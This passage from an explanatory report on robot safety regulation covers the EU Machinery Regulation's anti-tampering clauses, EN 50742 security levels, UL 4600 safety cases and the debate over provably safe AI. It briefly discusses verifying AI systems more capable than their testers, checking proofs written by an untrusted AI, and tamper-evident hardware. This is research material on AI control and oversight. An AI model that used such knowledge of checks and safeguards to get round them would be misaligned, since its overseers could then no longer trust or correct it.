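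The scope leaves out robots that:

- work in non-industrial environments
- travel solely under a person's control, for example by remote control
- carry riders, or are worn, like exoskeletons
- fly, or travel on or under water
- clean floors commercially, or count as road vehicles
- only follow a mechanical guide

It also leaves out the hazards of extreme climates, freezers, strong magnetic fields, vertical surfaces, underground sites, special hygiene rules, corrosive or explosive surroundings, nuclear sites, radiation and dangerous loads such as molten metal.

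The humanoid in the Saratov shop would be outside this scope because the shop is open to the public. The draft would also not cover the hazards of cold for a legged robot in a frozen-food warehouse, even though the warehouse is an industrial site. The draft covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and its scope does not mention sabotage. A maker who claims to follow ISO 25785-1 before it is published is following a draft that can still change.

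### The EU Machinery Regulation

As of 6 December 2026, the EU's old Machinery Directive still governs new machines. Its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to a machine does not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and must protect them and the hardware that carries the relevant signals "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software, authorised or not.

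Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It doesn't specify the force, duration, number of false sensors or level of skill involved. As with foreseeable behaviour in IEEE 2846, someone else has to supply the numbers. Footage of a delivery robot being slammed onto a pavement has been viewed millions of times, so a maker could hardly call such attacks unforeseeable. But one maker could design for a 60 N shove and another for 600 N, and both could claim to comply until an authority or a court disagreed. It is also arguable whether a shove counts as an attempt against the control system.

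Section 1.3.1 is just as open, requiring a machine to be stable enough not to overturn or fall during any action that involves it, without defining a test push. But the regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the instructions must state the conditions in which the machine is stable and the risks that remain. An assessor should look in those documents for the bounds of a safety claim. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety, so a buyer in the EU can also check a phrase like "in any form" against the instructions.

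Section 1.2.6 requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, which is a further difficulty for humanoids because they need power to stay standing. A maker might rely on a backup battery, a fence or a posture that needs no power, but would have to show that the measure works for the failures it is meant to cover.

### Recent changes to the EU rules

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed EU law so that the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 3, which *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces in full, does not change the January 2027 date from which the Machinery Regulation applies.

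In CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), five industry associations asked the Commission to delay section 1.1.9 and the rule on software logs until 11 December 2027. They argued that unclear requirements would lead to different levels of safety across the EU, and estimated that compliance would cost over €1 million for each basic machine design. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed any delay.

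### What the tampering standards ask for

A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to turn the legal wording on corruption into technical requirements. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported on 5 October 2026 that the final draft was out for its last vote, so details may still change.

The earlier public draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data, which does not cover cutting a brake cable or pushing a robot over. The draft sets four security levels, from 0 for a completely isolated safety system to 3 for one that an attacker is likely to reach, for example over the internet. Checks on users and software become stricter from level 1 to level 3, but all three levels require only that physical tampering be detectable, for example from a broken seal. A cover that anyone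 can open in seconds could therefore meet the physical tampering requirement at the highest level, as long as opening it breaks a seal.

The draft is stricter in that designers may not reduce protection on the grounds that an attack on their machine seems unlikely, since nobody can predict whether someone will try. They may still consider how much skill and access an attack would need.

ISO 10218-1:2025 includes cybersecurity for the first time, but only as far as it affects the safety of industrial robots. One clause, less than a page long, covers cybersecurity in the robot's design, and another covers it in the instruction handbook. In China, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids on 2 December 2026. The standard would require each robot to have a tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).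 The identifier would help establish which robot was involved in an attack, but would not make the robot more stable when pushed.

### Recording assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, an American standard aimed mainly at driverless vehicles, requires one. Its assumptions need support like its other claims, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the system is in service.

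After 400 trips without a push above 60 N, the delivery robot's maker could claim that such pushes occur on at most 7.5 trips in 1,000. If the fleet then records 12 trips with such a push in its first 1,000, the safety case loses part of its support, even if no robot has hit anyone. The maker then has to change the robot, the route or the claim. However, UL 4600 sets no maximum risk, so a maker can present a complete and honest safety case and still accept too much risk.

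ISO 21448 covers harm caused by road vehicles in which nothing is faulty, as in the Cruise dragging. Developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. For example, a person under the bumper is a triggering condition for a design that assumes nobody is there. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then test and redesign to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of the vehicle's functions, so an assessor has to look elsewhere for coverage of tampering.

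### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to do much more than support a safety case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees for AI systems that may become more capable than the people testing them. The approach combines a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of the acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

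The main argument for this approach is that tests cover only a sample of cases. In the Zurich study, for example, random pushes missed a weakness that a learned adversary found. A proof covers every case in its model, including those a clever opponent would look for. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could use proofs written by an AI they do not trust.

The world model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of predicting everything. The wheeled robot's model, for example, assumes that a push of up to 60 N could come at any moment, so it doesn't need to include people's reasons for pushing the robot.

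Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, extend the guarantee to hardware. They propose chips that run only code with a valid proof, in enclosures that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys the chips need. They base their case on the fact that no intelligence, however great, can do what mathematics or physics rules out.

This is most convincing for a computer in a guarded building, where a chip that disables itself does little harm. A humanoid that shuts down because someone has opened its cover may fall on that person, and an adversary could trigger the shutdown. An enclosure also doesn't protect a robot from hazards in its surroundings, such as oil on the floor.

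### The case against

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof is about symbols, so applying it to physical events requires an accurate model of the objects involved and accurate measurements of their starting state. Engineers can get close to this for a simple machine over a short time, but not for a human body or a city. He also points out that a proof about a physical device can't establish that the actual machine matches the one in the proof. Someone has to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it, to confirm that it still does.

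Designers can set pessimistic bounds only for hazards they have thought of, such as a push. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes how an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 after its radar detected the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because nobody had thought to include the moon.

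Ammann (2025), one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the guarantees always depended on a model and that engineers in other safety-critical fields already rely on imperfect models. Aircraft designers, for example, calculate loads with simplified equations and add a margin. This answers the objection that a model must be complete to be useful, but it is less persuasive for a new kind of robot on a public street, because aircraft designers learned which effects they could leave out from decades of tests and accidents.

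Both sides accept that a proof depends on its model, but they disagree about whether anyone can build good enough models for the systems that could do the most harm. Nobody has yet built one for a robot that moves freely among the public.

### How a conditional proof narrows the search

A more modest position between these two is that a conditional proof narrows the possible causes of a failure. When the truck got too close to the vehicle ahead, at least one of the proof's assumptions had to be false, because the proof itself was correct. In this case it was the assumption about the brakes. Without the proof, the researchers would also have had to suspect the filter's basic logic.

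A proof narrows the search for possible failures more when its premises are specific. "The model of the robot's motion is right" covers worn tyres, a heavy parcel, a loose wheel and everything else that affects motion, whereas a mechanic can quickly test "the brakes deliver at least 180 N". A team can test most premises separately for a wheeled robot in a closed warehouse. For a humanoid in a family home, the larger danger may be the premises that nobody has written down, which the proof does not help find.

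### Cheaper proofs about code

Proving properties of software has recently become much easier. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Earlier, experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

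These proofs have conditions too. One set shows that certain test programs for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but it covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a fixed size.

The same methods could remove real faults from a safety filter. The wheeled robot's rule limits acceleration to a·(α·h/v − 1), where v is the speed. When the robot stands still, the formula divides by zero, and careless code could crash or issue a meaningless command. A proof that the program returns a permitted command for every possible input would rule this out, and an engineer could repeat it after each software update.

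However, the numbers in the program would be no more reliable than before. The proof would use 3 m/s² as the braking rate on both dry paving and wet leaves, and would rely on the sensor's distance readings even if someone had covered it with a photograph of an empty street. To support the delivery robot's range-error bound, its maker still needs about 30,000 stops without an error above 10 cm. At one stop every two minutes, that takes 1,000 hours of driving, and the maker would have to start again with a new model of laser scanner.
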